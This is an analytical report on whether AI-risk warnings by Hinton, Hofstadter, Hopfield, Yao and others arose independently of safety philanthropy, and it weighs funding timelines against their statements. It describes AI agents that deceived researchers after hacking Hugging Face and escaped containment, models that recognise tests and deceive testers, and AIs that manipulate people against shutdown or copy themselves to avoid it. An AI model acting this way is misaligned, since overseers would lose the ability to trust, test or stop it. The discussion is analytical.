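As evidence, he cited an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton said that the agents had been told to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked out how to collaborate and deceived the human researchers about what they had done. In August he had given a more careful account of the summer's escapes to CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026), saying that the companies had been "a bit sloppy" about containment and that the agents then pursued the hacking goals people had built into them. These cases support his claim that agents will go further than anyone intended and hide it, but they are weaker evidence that agents seek control in general, since breaking into systems was close to what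 the agents were supposed to be practising.

Hinton also has a second argument for the same conclusion. If there are several very capable AI systems and one is better at copying itself, it will displace the others, as a more infectious strain of a virus does. He told Lazarus it was not clear that being nice to humans would help a system make more copies. This argument requires that systems vary and can copy themselves without permission, but not that any system reasons its way to wanting power.

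The claim about control is the least original part of Hinton's case. Steve Omohundro published it in 2008, and Bostrom's book made it central under the name of instrumental goals. The spoon example is Hinton's, but every funded researcher in the field knew the principle by 2023, so any agreement between him and them is weak evidence of whether he reached it independently.

### Why people could not stop it

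In 2023 Hinton returned to his 2015 remark about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, and challenged Lazarus to think of examples. He dismissed Covid because the virus causes trouble without being in charge. The only real example he knew was a baby and its mother, who cannot stand the baby's crying and cares about its welfare. He added that the gap in intelligence there is much smaller than the one he expects between people and machines. At the November 2026 lecture he compared human oversight of such a machine to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

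One objection is that less clever people often direct cleverer ones, as when ministers give orders to physicists. But ministers rely on salaries, laws and the police, and a machine much cleverer than everyone might not be subject to any of these. A more serious objection is that evolution gave the creatures in Hinton's examples their goals long before anyone tried to control them, whereas people choose how to train an AI. A pattern among animals is therefore weak evidence about machines whose motives we can partly shape. Hinton has come to agree, as his later proposal shows.

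When Lazarus asked about unplugging the machine, Hinton answered with a joke from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Brown reports a better answer that Hinton gave at a conference the same week. He said AI systems will have read "everything Machiavelli ever wrote" and will be very good at manipulating us if they are much smarter than us. A system that cannot pull a lever can persuade a person to pull it. Wiener had worried in 1960 that the person at the off switch would notice the problem too late, while Hinton worried that the machine would persuade that person not to use the switch.

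Hinton's three premises are an argument for loss of control. Extinction requires a further step, which he treats fairly casually. In 2023 he said the machines might keep us for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". In September 2026 he said that a benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when it had to, but would often take control because that is how to get things done. Elsewhere he has mentioned cyberattacks and engineered viruses as ways it might kill us. People could permanently lose control of such a system and survive, and his premises do not settle whether that is more likely than extinction.

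### What his percentages mean

In May 2023 Hinton did not want to give a probability. When Lazarus pushed him, he said that if you have two alternatives and understand very little, you should say 50%. He was saying, in effect, that he did not know. He credited the idea to Pascal, but philosophers call it the principle of indifference and usually associate it with Laplace. Its well-known flaw is that the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If you count extinction, survival without control and survival with control as three alternatives, the chance of extinction becomes a third.

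*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Hinton as saying in 2024, "I actually think the risk is more than 50 percent". He explained that he does not usually say so because other people think it is lower, and that 10–20% takes into account the opinions of everyone he knows.

That explanation matters for whether Hinton's estimate is independent. The figure journalists attach to his name largely reflects the views of his acquaintances, some of whom have had safety-philanthropy money and some of whom, like his fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, are far more optimistic. Adjusting your opinion towards those of well-informed colleagues is sensible, but you then can't count the adjusted figure as separate evidence alongside theirs. The adjustment also made Hinton sound less alarmed than he was.

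The 10–20% has also referred to different outcomes. Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more* (2024) reports that Hinton, on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, raised an earlier estimate of 10% for the destruction of humanity within 30 years. In a CBS interview covered by Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, the 10–20% was the chance that AI systems "will take over", a broader category. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a report of a conference session, gives his estimate as 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years. He called the CBS figure a "wild guess" and the conference figure a gut feeling.

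Hinton's estimates of when a catastrophe might happen have changed more than his estimates of how likely it is. On BBC *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, the presenter asked him about Jacob Coxon's claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and Hinton said that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays the exchange from Business Insider. Hinton added that he used to think a catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. If we took the numbers literally, a 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years would be about 0.35% a year, while the same risk over ten years would be about 1.05% a year, three times as high. Given how he describes the inputs, this calculation shouldn't be relied on, but it shows that his opinion could change even if his percentage stayed the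 same.

### Machines that care

In 2023 Hinton told the conference that Brown covered, "I wish I had a nice, simple solution I could push, but I don't." By August 2025 he was proposing one, which the press called giving AI "maternal instincts". CNN reported it in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025), along with his estimate that human-level AI would arrive in five to 20 years.

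Hinton explained the idea to CNN again in August 2026. He said there are two ways to survive. One is to keep power over the machines, which he expects to fail once they are much smarter than us. The other is to build them to care about us more than about themselves. That possibility had made him "a little less scared in the last year or so". He complained that the big companies were working on making AI smarter and neglecting every other quality one would want in a being.

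The proposal turns the single exception he had allowed in 2015, the mother and her baby, into a plan. But maternal instincts evolved over a very long time, and Hinton does not say how an engineer would build them into a neural network. He also tends to understate how limited a baby's control is. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but she decides where it lives. People with a motherly superintelligence might avoid extinction but still lose control, which many of those who worry about AI would regard as a defeat.

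### Jensen Huang's objection

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, criticized Hinton on Ezra Klein's podcast. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Klein asked him about Hinton's 10–20% estimate, this time described as the chance of societal collapse. Huang replied that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. He called such predictions hurtful because they might scare young people out of going to college. He also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

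Hinton answered in the *Guardian* on 13 October. According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said you would not get on a bus if someone told you it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that a few years ago people had dismissed rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

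Huang is right about where the number comes from, and Hinton had said as much on CNN two months earlier. The bus comparison fails as a reply to Huang because it starts from a known 10% chance. But Hinton's argument doesn't depend on that figure, since most people would refuse to board at 1%, and many at much less. To defend boarding, Huang would have to show that the risk is tiny, not just that nobody can calculate it. Hinton sometimes makes the opposite mistake. He told *Newsnight* that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but also that it would be silly to put it at only 1%.

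Hinton's forecasting record is poor, with errors in both directions. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, but radiologists are still at work. In 2015 he expected AI no sooner than 2070, which now looks much too slow, especially to him, so his errors do not show a habit of exaggerating how fast AI will improve. The claim that "it's all happened" goes too far, since agents have broken out of tests and hacked companies but have not taken over anything that people could not take back.

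Huang's company sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so his income depends on the industry that Hinton wants to restrain. Here he argued about evidence and did not mention Hinton's funding, although Hinton had some by then.

### Who has paid

Goldberg (2026) announced the gift for Toronto's Faculty of Arts and Science on 7 January 2026, and the university repeated the news nine days later. The US$700,000 from Good Ventures supports Hinton's work as a "high-profile global ambassador for AI safety" through the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, and is meant to let him choose the most productive events and conversations. Goldberg doesn't say how the money is divided between staff, travel and other uses, or whether Hinton himself receives any. The gift is still direct funding because it pays for his advocacy.

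The funding's start date is less certain. A copy of the funder's grants database lists what looks like the same gift, dated June 2025, as three years of support for the institute's safety work. No record on the funder's own site confirms this. A 2025 snapshot of the site's grants list, under the funder's old name, Open Philanthropy, shows three grants to the University of Toronto, none for this amount. The match is therefore inferred from the amount, recipient and subject. If the match is correct, Hinton had been warning the public for about two years before the money arrived, and the public learned of the gift about six months later.

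The gift comes to about $233,000 a year over three years. The total is 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving put into AI safety and security in 2025. Hinton said philanthropy is very important for AI safety, but called it a problem that philanthropists pay for most of the work. He thinks companies should pay for most of it, and complains that they put 99% of their investment into making models smarter and 1% into safety.

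Two of the other Toronto grants were for work on AI. The funder gave $520,000 for machine learning research in 2020 and $80,000 in January 2023 for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both grants went to colleagues of Hinton's, so he had institutional funding in the sense used here when he left Google. The connection is faint because the $600,000 was for other people's research, and Hinton was an emeritus professor with a job at Google. A critic would need to explain how the grants led him to change his mind about the brain.

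Hinton's ties to the safety field have since become much closer. He co-founded the AI Safety Foundation, a Canadian charity for public education. *AI Risks and Rewards in the Hinton Lecture Spotlight* (Rickwood, 2024) lists him on the charity's board with two Toronto researchers, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse. Both of these close allies have worked for Anthropic, an AI company whose critics accuse it of profiting from alarm. Grosse works on its alignment team. Duvenaud used to lead a team there and is now a co-director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, according to LawZero's *David Duvenaud*.

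The foundation's main activity is the Hinton Lectures, a yearly public series in Toronto. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley gave the first in 2024. Global Risk Institute's *The Hinton Lectures™* (2025) describes the second, by Owain Evans, and Paul Christiano gave the third in November 2026. (Field, writing for Forbes Australia, mistakenly calls the 2026 lectures the inaugural ones.) All three lecturers are established safety researchers. The visible funding is corporate. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) names the insurer Manulife as presenting partner, the telecoms company TELUS as evening sponsor, and the Global Risk Institute, which advises financial firms, as a founding partner. None of them is a safety donor, although an insurer and a risk institute have an ordinary business interest in discussing risk.

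Hinton has received far more money from the AI industry than from charity. Google bought his company for $44 million in 2012 and employed him for a decade. According to news reports of a 2021 funding round, he also invested in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models. These interests would normally lead a person to play down the dangers of AI, but in 2023 Hinton was telling people that it might kill them. He was arguably kind to Google that year, praising its restraint and blaming Microsoft for starting the race to release chatbots.

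The Logic's *Doom Inc* presents the headlines about AI risk as the product of a coordinated and well-funded effort, and names Hinton as one of its most prominent voices. The payments it cites went to organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, not to him. In 2023, Hinton hardly needed the amplification that a well-funded movement can give a famous scientist. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* describes him talking that year to Senators Bernie Sanders and Jon Ossoff, Chuck Schumer's office and the White House, all before any known grant.

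### Statements before and after the gift

Hinton's interviews from May 2023 make a good "before", and his many interviews between August and November 2026, when the gift was public, can serve as the "after".

| | May 2023 | August to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is like | Aliens who have landed and speak very good English | "Alien beings" that we are creating |
| Why it is dangerous | It will seek control to achieve its other goals | The same |
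| Can people control it? | Only the baby and mother suggest so | Probably not, but it might care about us |
| Chance of disaster | Reluctant to say, 50% if pressed | About 10–20%, a "wild guess" |
| When | Smarter than people in perhaps five to 20 years | Catastrophe possible in ten years or less |
| Slowing down | No chance of a pause | In favour |
| What governments should do | No simple solution | Independent tests of models, an international body |

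Hinton's account of the danger has barely changed. He used the alien comparison in the week he left Google, before the Good Ventures grant, and again in the *Guardian* in October 2026. He repeated it to Kennedy the next month (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026). His points about control as a subgoal and about mothers and babies are also unchanged.

The probability Hinton gives in public is, if anything, lower than before the grant, and his one new idea about survival has made him less frightened. The idea reached the press in August 2025, two months after the grant date in the copied database, so the grant could have influenced it. But a donor paying for fear would not have wanted this change.

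Most of the changes were in Hinton's proposed remedies, which is where one would look first for a donor's influence. In 2023 he proposed nothing about extinction and only hoped that countries would cooperate because they all face the same threat. In September 2026 he wanted independent evaluators to test AI models, and told senators this was like the Food and Drug Administration checking medicines. In October he signed a letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing models that can hack. Safety donors pay people to work on measures like these.

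The gift does not explain Hinton's turn to regulation very well, because he was already calling for more regulation of AI safety in December 2024, six months before the earliest possible date of the gift. By then he had also spent a year and a half talking to politicians, who tend to ask for policy advice.

The gift does not explain Hinton's shorter timeline either. In the university's announcement of the gift, he said AI would probably become smarter than people "in the next few decades", a more relaxed estimate than he had given in 2023. He did not speak of ten years or less until September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' systems. Those events fit the change much better than a payment made a year or more earlier.

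It is harder to tell whether the gift influenced his support for slowing down. In 2023 he thought a pause was impossible because China would not join in. In September 2026 he told the *Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. By November, when asked whether he would join a careful company like Anthropic or try to slow everyone down, he favored slowing down. This came after the gift, and some safety donors also want a slowdown. But by then Anthropic had called for a slower pace and OpenAI had backed the call, so Hinton's view was shifting along with much of the industry's. He may also have wanted a slowdown all along and only become less sure that it was impossible.

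The gift could have affected how often people hear Hinton, which a comparison of his words would miss. Its stated purpose is to help him reach the audiences that matter most. Checking whether it has would require counting his appearances before and after June 2025 and allowing for the Nobel Prize he won in October 2024, which must have brought him more invitations than any grant.

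## Douglas Hofstadter and John Hopfield

In May 2014, nine years before Hinton's public warning, Douglas Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers that AI terrified him. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has spent much of his career studying how people think by analogy. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), about minds, music and mathematics, drew many readers into AI research. John Hopfield, a physicist at Princeton, designed one of the best-known early neural networks and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics with Hinton.

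Published accounts of Hofstadter's and Hopfield's careers and warnings mention no grants from safety philanthropy to either man, before or after his warnings. This is weaker evidence than a search of every funder's records would be. Hofstadter is the more useful case because he has explained at length how he came to be afraid.

### Decades of doubt

Hofstadter regards the brain as a physical object that a computer could in principle simulate, so he never thought machine intelligence was impossible, but he doubted that anybody would achieve it soon. When he learnt about computers around 1960, a single typing error could ruin a program, and getting such rigid machines to behave fluidly seemed likely to take centuries.

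In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game by saying "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembers finding this far-fetched even in 1979. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through vast numbers of possible moves.

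By then Hofstadter was already wondering what would follow if machines overtook people. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that in about 1993 he wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?" In it he asked whether intelligent machines that succeeded us would count as "us", as our great-great-grandchildren will. A few years later he changed the date in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether to make it 2033, eight years away.

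Much of this worry came from the books of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects self-improving machines to bring about a "Singularity", a period of change too fast for people to follow. Hofstadter doubted the prediction but organised meetings to discuss it. One, held at Stanford in April 2000, three months before MIRI was founded, was titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kevin Kelly, who took part along with Kurzweil, Bill Joy and the roboticist Hans Moravec, insists in a Technium piece of the same title that the question was serious.

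In May 2006 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, held a free Singularity Summit with Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, announced in the institute's *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006). Hofstadter spoke as a sceptic. According to an attendee's blog post, *short attention span theater* (2006), he used his own cartoons to refute Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers. According to another blogger's summary of his talk, *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, he doubted the short timescales but worried that mainstream scientists ignored the core ideas without a serious argument against them.

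He was gloomier in a September 2007 interview, which Cohen (2008) published in English as *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following ''I am a Strange Loop''*. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* highlighted his remark that Kurzweil's vision "certainly would spell the end of human life". Kurzweil wants people to merge with machines, so Hofstadter may have meant the end of a recognisably human way of living rather than mass death.

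### The meeting at Google

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis under Hofstadter, opens her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* with the meeting of May 2014. About 20 engineers had come to hear Hofstadter, and several said that reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when young had led them into AI. He told them he was terrified and could not understand why people were "rushing ahead blindly and deliriously" to build such things.

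Hofstadter's examples were chess and music. He admitted he had been "dead wrong" about chess, but music upset him far more. He had written in 1979 that a program would have to make its own way through the world, with all the feelings that involves, before it could compose as Chopin or Bach did. He later came across EMI, a program that imitated composers. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, a pianist played a little-known Chopin mazurka and one of EMI's imitations, and Hofstadter asked the audience which was which. Many of the music faculty chose wrongly. This is weak evidence, since half of an audience guessing at random would also choose wrongly. But Hofstadter had played EMI's mazurkas on his own piano, and he said they threatened what he most cherished about humanity.

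Mitchell explains that Hofstadter feared intelligence and creativity would prove too easy to produce, and that the human spirit would turn out to be a "bag of tricks", not that AI would become too clever or too malicious. Some of the remarks she quotes go further. He thought Kurzweil might be right after all, in which case "we will be superseded" and his own children would be left in the dust. The engineers were unmoved. Several expected human-level AI within 30 years and saw nothing terrifying in it.

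Mitchell took her quotations from a follow-up interview, so the engineers may not have heard those exact words. She repeated the story on Sean Carroll's podcast, in *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, but her retelling doesn't corroborate it. The date is secure enough for this report because her book came out four years before Hinton's warning, so she can't have adjusted the story to fit it.

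In public, Hofstadter continued to sound like a sceptic. David Brooks (2023), in *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’*, recalls taking comfort from a 2018 essay in which Hofstadter wrote that Google Translate "doesn't even know that words stand for things". Hofstadter later published a list of silly questions that had fooled GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early language models. His scepticism was more consistent with his terror than it seems, because he thought the programs were shallow and feared that shallow programs might be enough.

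### The interview of June 2023

By the summer of 2023 Hofstadter thought they probably were. In a podcast interview posted at the end of June, he called it "a very traumatic experience" to have his core beliefs about the world start collapsing. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) lists the systems he held responsible, from Deep Blue and the programs that beat the best Go players to systems that translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. The language models he named in the interview were ChatGPT and GPT-4. He thought people might be eclipsed in five years, or 20, and then said he had no idea.

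One of the beliefs that collapsed was Hofstadter's own theory of the self. He had argued for decades that a self arises from "strange loops", in which a system represents itself and that representation affects what the system does. He did not expect full human intelligence to come from anything much simpler in design than a brain. But in a language model, signals travel in one direction through a stack of layers, from the input text to a choice of next word. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network.

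The model does have a loop, because it adds the chosen word to the text and then runs again on the longer text, but the loop is very narrow. If the model picks from 100,000 possible words, at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, pass from the top layer back to the bottom. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, doesn't count this as self-reference. He points out that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well enough defined to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into it. Models can discuss themselves fluently, but that ability came as a by-product.

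Hofstadter's reason for changing his mind probably could not have come from a donor. A theory he had defended since the 1970s had failed, and he had something to lose by admitting it. This is better evidence that he was independent of donors than that he is right about the danger. Someone whose theory of intelligence has just failed should become less sure of any prediction about machines, whether of fast or slow progress, but Hofstadter went from expecting progress to take centuries to fearing it would take five years. He also says very little about why a cleverer machine would harm anyone, which is the question Hinton spends most of his effort on.

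Within about ten days, Hofstadter was sceptical again. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he examined an answer GPT-4 had generated, in his voice, about why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and called it "a travesty from top to bottom". According to The Decoder, the danger he saw there was that people would trust chatbots until society could no longer tell what was true. He may simply have been in two minds, since he told Brooks that same month that ChatGPT was doing things he had never imagined it could. That remark makes it harder to reconcile the essay with the interview by saying that the essay was about what GPT-4 could do and the interview about where AI was heading.

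Two years later, in June 2025, Horgan asked Hofstadter whether AI still scared him. Hofstadter said yes and compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and accelerates for fun until "the fatal crash". No statement of his from 2026 is known.

### Destroyed or outclassed

In 2023, Hofstadter described two possible outcomes. In the first, the systems we have created destroy us. He said it wasn't clear that this would happen, "but it's certainly conceivable". In the second, people survive but become a very small phenomenon compared with something far more intelligent, which would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He dwelt on the second outcome and returned to it in 2025, when he said humanity might end up like cockroaches or amoebas after designing its own successors.

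Hofstadter objects to the existence of a machine that makes human minds look trivial. This concern is different from extinction, since a species can be outclassed and still survive, as cockroaches do alongside humans. It is also not quite the same as loss of control. An AI that obeyed every instruction, never deceived anyone, and composed better mazurkas than Chopin would delight people who worry about control, but Hofstadter would be nearly as miserable as before. An AI could also kill everyone without outclassing anyone, for example if a fairly stupid one helped somebody design a plague.

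In his essay on the year 2493, Hofstadter raises a third possibility, in which humans die out and machines carry on in their place. That would be extinction in the sense used here. For Hofstadter, whether it would also be a tragedy depends on whether the machines count as "us", and he has never settled that question.

Hofstadter therefore belongs in the comparison group mainly because he fears that AI will displace humanity, and only weakly because he fears that it will kill us. Turing is his nearest predecessor, since the 1951 broadcast was also mostly about the humiliation of being superseded. Being superseded may not be a catastrophe at all. People still play chess, and Hofstadter has written that Deep Blue only showed chess to be more mechanical than we had realised. He would presumably answer that people can accept being surpassed at one game, but not at everything at once.

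The distinction matters for the argument about money because the two fears call for different remedies. Safety donors fund research into controlling AI and work on rules for building it, which might prevent a disaster. Neither would help if the problem is that machines are better than we are. The only remedy for that would be not to build them, and Hofstadter thinks their momentum is unstoppable. Asked in 2023 what people could learn from the discovery of fire, he suggested caution, then said that we may already have set the forest on fire and that he saw no way of going back. That pessimism would make it awkward for him to campaign for new rules.

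### How independent was he?

Futurists were the first people to disturb Hofstadter. He was writing and organising meetings about machine successors in the 1990s, when no safety donors existed. His talk at the 2006 Summit brought him into contact with an institute that later depended on such donors' money, but as far as anyone knows he wasn't paid. He went there to disagree with the main speaker, so it would be odd to treat the invitation as the source of his fear. When he spoke at Google in 2014, he had been worrying for about 20 years, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was still two months from publication.

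However, Kurzweil and Moravec were also standard reading for the founders of the AI safety movement. Hofstadter drew on some of the same books as the funded researchers, so his ideas are not independent of theirs, although he did not share their funding. His own contribution was the evidence from chess, music and analogy that persuaded him Kurzweil and Moravec might be right.

In the June 2023 interview, Hofstadter brought up Hinton, who had left Google the month before, and quoted him as saying that part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton's example may well have encouraged Hofstadter to say publicly at that point what he had been saying in private, but it can't explain the private fear, which Mitchell had already described in print.

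### Hopfield and the thing hidden in the works

Hopfield's warning is much shorter, and it makes most sense in the light of the network that won him the Nobel Prize. The network, which he published in 1982, stores patterns and can recover a whole one from a damaged piece. It works as follows:

1. Each unit is in one of two states, +1 or −1, and every unit is connected to every other.
2. To store a pattern, strengthen the connection between each pair of units that match in it, and weaken the connection between each pair that differ.
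3. To recall a pattern, start from a damaged copy. Let one unit at a time add up the signals it receives, each multiplied by the strength of the connection, and switch to +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative.
4. Stop when no unit wants to switch.

Hopfield borrowed a quantity from physics to show that step 4 always arrives. If sᵢ is the state of unit *i* and wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to unit *j*, the energy of the network is

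E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

added up over all pairs. Every switch lowers E, so the network runs downhill until it comes to rest, normally in the stored pattern closest to where it started. No single unit contains the memory, which is a property of the whole collection.

The network also has resting states that nobody stored. The formula depends only on products of two units' states, so reversing every unit leaves E unchanged, and the exact negative of each stored pattern is as stable as the pattern itself. If you store three unrelated patterns in a large network, it will usually acquire another resting state in which each unit takes the majority vote of the three. One can predict these unintended states with a few lines of algebra, but nobody can do the same for a modern language model.

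Hopfield, then 91, made essentially this point on 8 October 2024, the day of the Nobel announcement, when he spoke by video from England to an audience at Princeton. According to the AFP report *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (CGTN, 2024), he said that you can know the parts of a system without knowing the collective properties that emerge when they interact, or whether "some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in the works". He said he was "very unnerved" by a technology that has no control and whose limits he could not work out.

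Hopfield's illustration was ice-nine, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-nine is an artificial crystal meant to help soldiers cross mud, but it accidentally freezes the world's oceans and brings down civilisation. Its makers understood its effect on a puddle but failed to consider its effect on the sea. The crystal has no goals, so the story is about an accident rather than machines that turn on us. Hopfield came closer to that more common fear in one other remark, when he worried about anything faster and bigger than we are and asked whether we can live with it peacefully.

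He gave no probability or date, and did not say that AI would kill everyone. He asked for understanding, which he called an essential need of the field. According to Princeton University's *Princeton’s John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024), he also said that AI was now where gene editing had been a few decades earlier, when he and other scientists drew up ethical guardrails for it. That comparison suggests he wanted research to continue under rules rather than be banned. On these remarks alone, he would be a borderline member of the comparison group.

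Hopfield had gone further in March 2023. His name is on the published list of signatories to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked whether we should develop minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart and replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. Some false names got onto the list in its first days, but there is no sign that Hopfield has disowned his signature.

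Hopfield's signature is better evidence of his independence from Hinton than his Nobel remarks. He signed about a month before Hinton left Google, in support of a pause that Hinton then thought impossible. By October 2024, Hopfield was mentioning Hinton by name and assuming that he agreed. But the signature shows only that Hopfield was willing to endorse other people's words. It also counts as contact without payment, because safety donors had supported the institute.

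Hopfield's funding came from outside safety philanthropy. Princeton University mentions a Guggenheim Fellowship in 1969 and a MacArthur award in 1983, which paid for five years of research. He retired from teaching in 2008, six years before Coefficient Giving began making grants. He has no known public statement about AI risk from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for including him is a signature and one press conference.

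## Andrew Yao and other senior researchers in China

Hinton, Hofstadter and Hopfield worked mostly in North America, where safety donors and the people they fund could easily reach them. The critics would find the same fear harder to explain in a Beijing scientist, who has a different employer, different funders and a government that does not take its ideas from effective altruists. The main candidate is Andrew Yao, a theoretical computer scientist at Tsinghua University and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Another is Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

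Neither man has a known grant from safety philanthropy, but both helped start a series of meetings that safety donors fund. Their cases can therefore be used to test whether contact without payment could explain a scientist's views.

### From dangerous owners to dangerous machines

Yao's earliest known public comments on the subject date from 10 June 2023, when he spoke on stage in Beijing with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) summarises the conversation. Yao said that people needed to solve their own problems before thinking about how to control AI. He said machines might try to change human behaviour, then corrected himself to say that, "more accurately", their owners might want to change other people's behaviour and hide that intention inside complicated programs. He wanted countries to agree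 on how to govern AI before an arms race began and before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

Yao was therefore worried about powerful people, and he did not mention extinction or machines with aims of their own. Russell, not Yao, warned that humanity might lose control of its future, as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans.

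By 2025 Yao was also worried about AI systems themselves. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," and reports that he called for attention to "existential risks". In a July 2025 interview in Shanghai, reported in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), he said that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, comes without theoretical guarantees.

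The point about guarantees comes naturally to a theorist. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting program will put every possible list in order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large language model will behave. Developers test the model instead, which gives much weaker assurance. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time, independently. The chance that it passes *n* tests without a fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 10,000 clean tests rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.03%, and a model that people use a million times a day could still misbehave 300 times a day.

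Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognise a test and deceive the testers, they may learn very little from 10,000 clean results. Yao's two remarks together therefore make a reasonable argument that people could lose control of AI, though he doesn't explain why a model would deceive anyone, or how deception would lead to extinction.

It is hard to say whether Yao concluded on his own that nobody can prove things about neural networks. He has spent his life proving things about algorithms, so he hardly needed a colleague to point this out. But Russell had made a very similar complaint beside him in June 2023, when he said that engineers can explain from an aeroplane's shape and engines why it stays in the air, while nobody can connect what happens inside a language model to the properties we want it to have.

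### Zhang's signature and Zeng's arguments

Zhang went on record earlier, in May 2023, when he signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the statement and lists Zhang among the signatories. TechNode (2023) named three Chinese experts who had signed by 31 May: Zhang, his Tsinghua colleague Xianyuan Zhan, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yao was not one of them.

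The declaration doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction or how to prevent it, so Zhang's signature shows that he took the risk seriously but not why. At a meeting that October, he himself said it was crucial for governments and companies to "invest heavily" in safety research. Most of the later evidence about his views comes from joint texts, which are a poor guide to what any one signatory would have written alone.

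Zeng is less eminent than Yao but has explained his views at greater length. Within days of signing, he published an article in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, calling for urgent global regulation. His research centre reposted it as Zeng (2023), *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He argued in part that we have not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect us.

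Zeng developed this in an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper. Developers train models partly on human feedback, rewarding answers that people prefer, and he thought this method might well fail for superintelligence. He would rather a superintelligence developed its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism than have people impose rules on it. This is close to Hinton's hope for machines that care about us, and Zeng doesn't say how to build one either. He also wanted an effective international body to coordinate AI governance, and said it was better to go a little slower than to lead humanity into irreversible danger.

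### The paper in *Science*

Yao and Zhang co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), one of the most detailed joint warnings about AI. The argument first circulated in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Four of the 25 authors worked at Chinese universities: Yao, Zhang, and the governance scholars Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao.

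The paper describes two routes to loss of control. In the first, an AI system develops a goal that nobody intended, either because the training reward captures only part of what the developers wanted or because the system meets situations that its training did not cover. It then pursues that goal by winning people's trust, acquiring money, and copying itself across servers so that nobody can shut it down. In the second, competition pushes companies and armies to hand over control even if the system doesn't scheme, because those that check every AI decision are slower and have higher costs than rivals that don't. The paper says that unchecked progress could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

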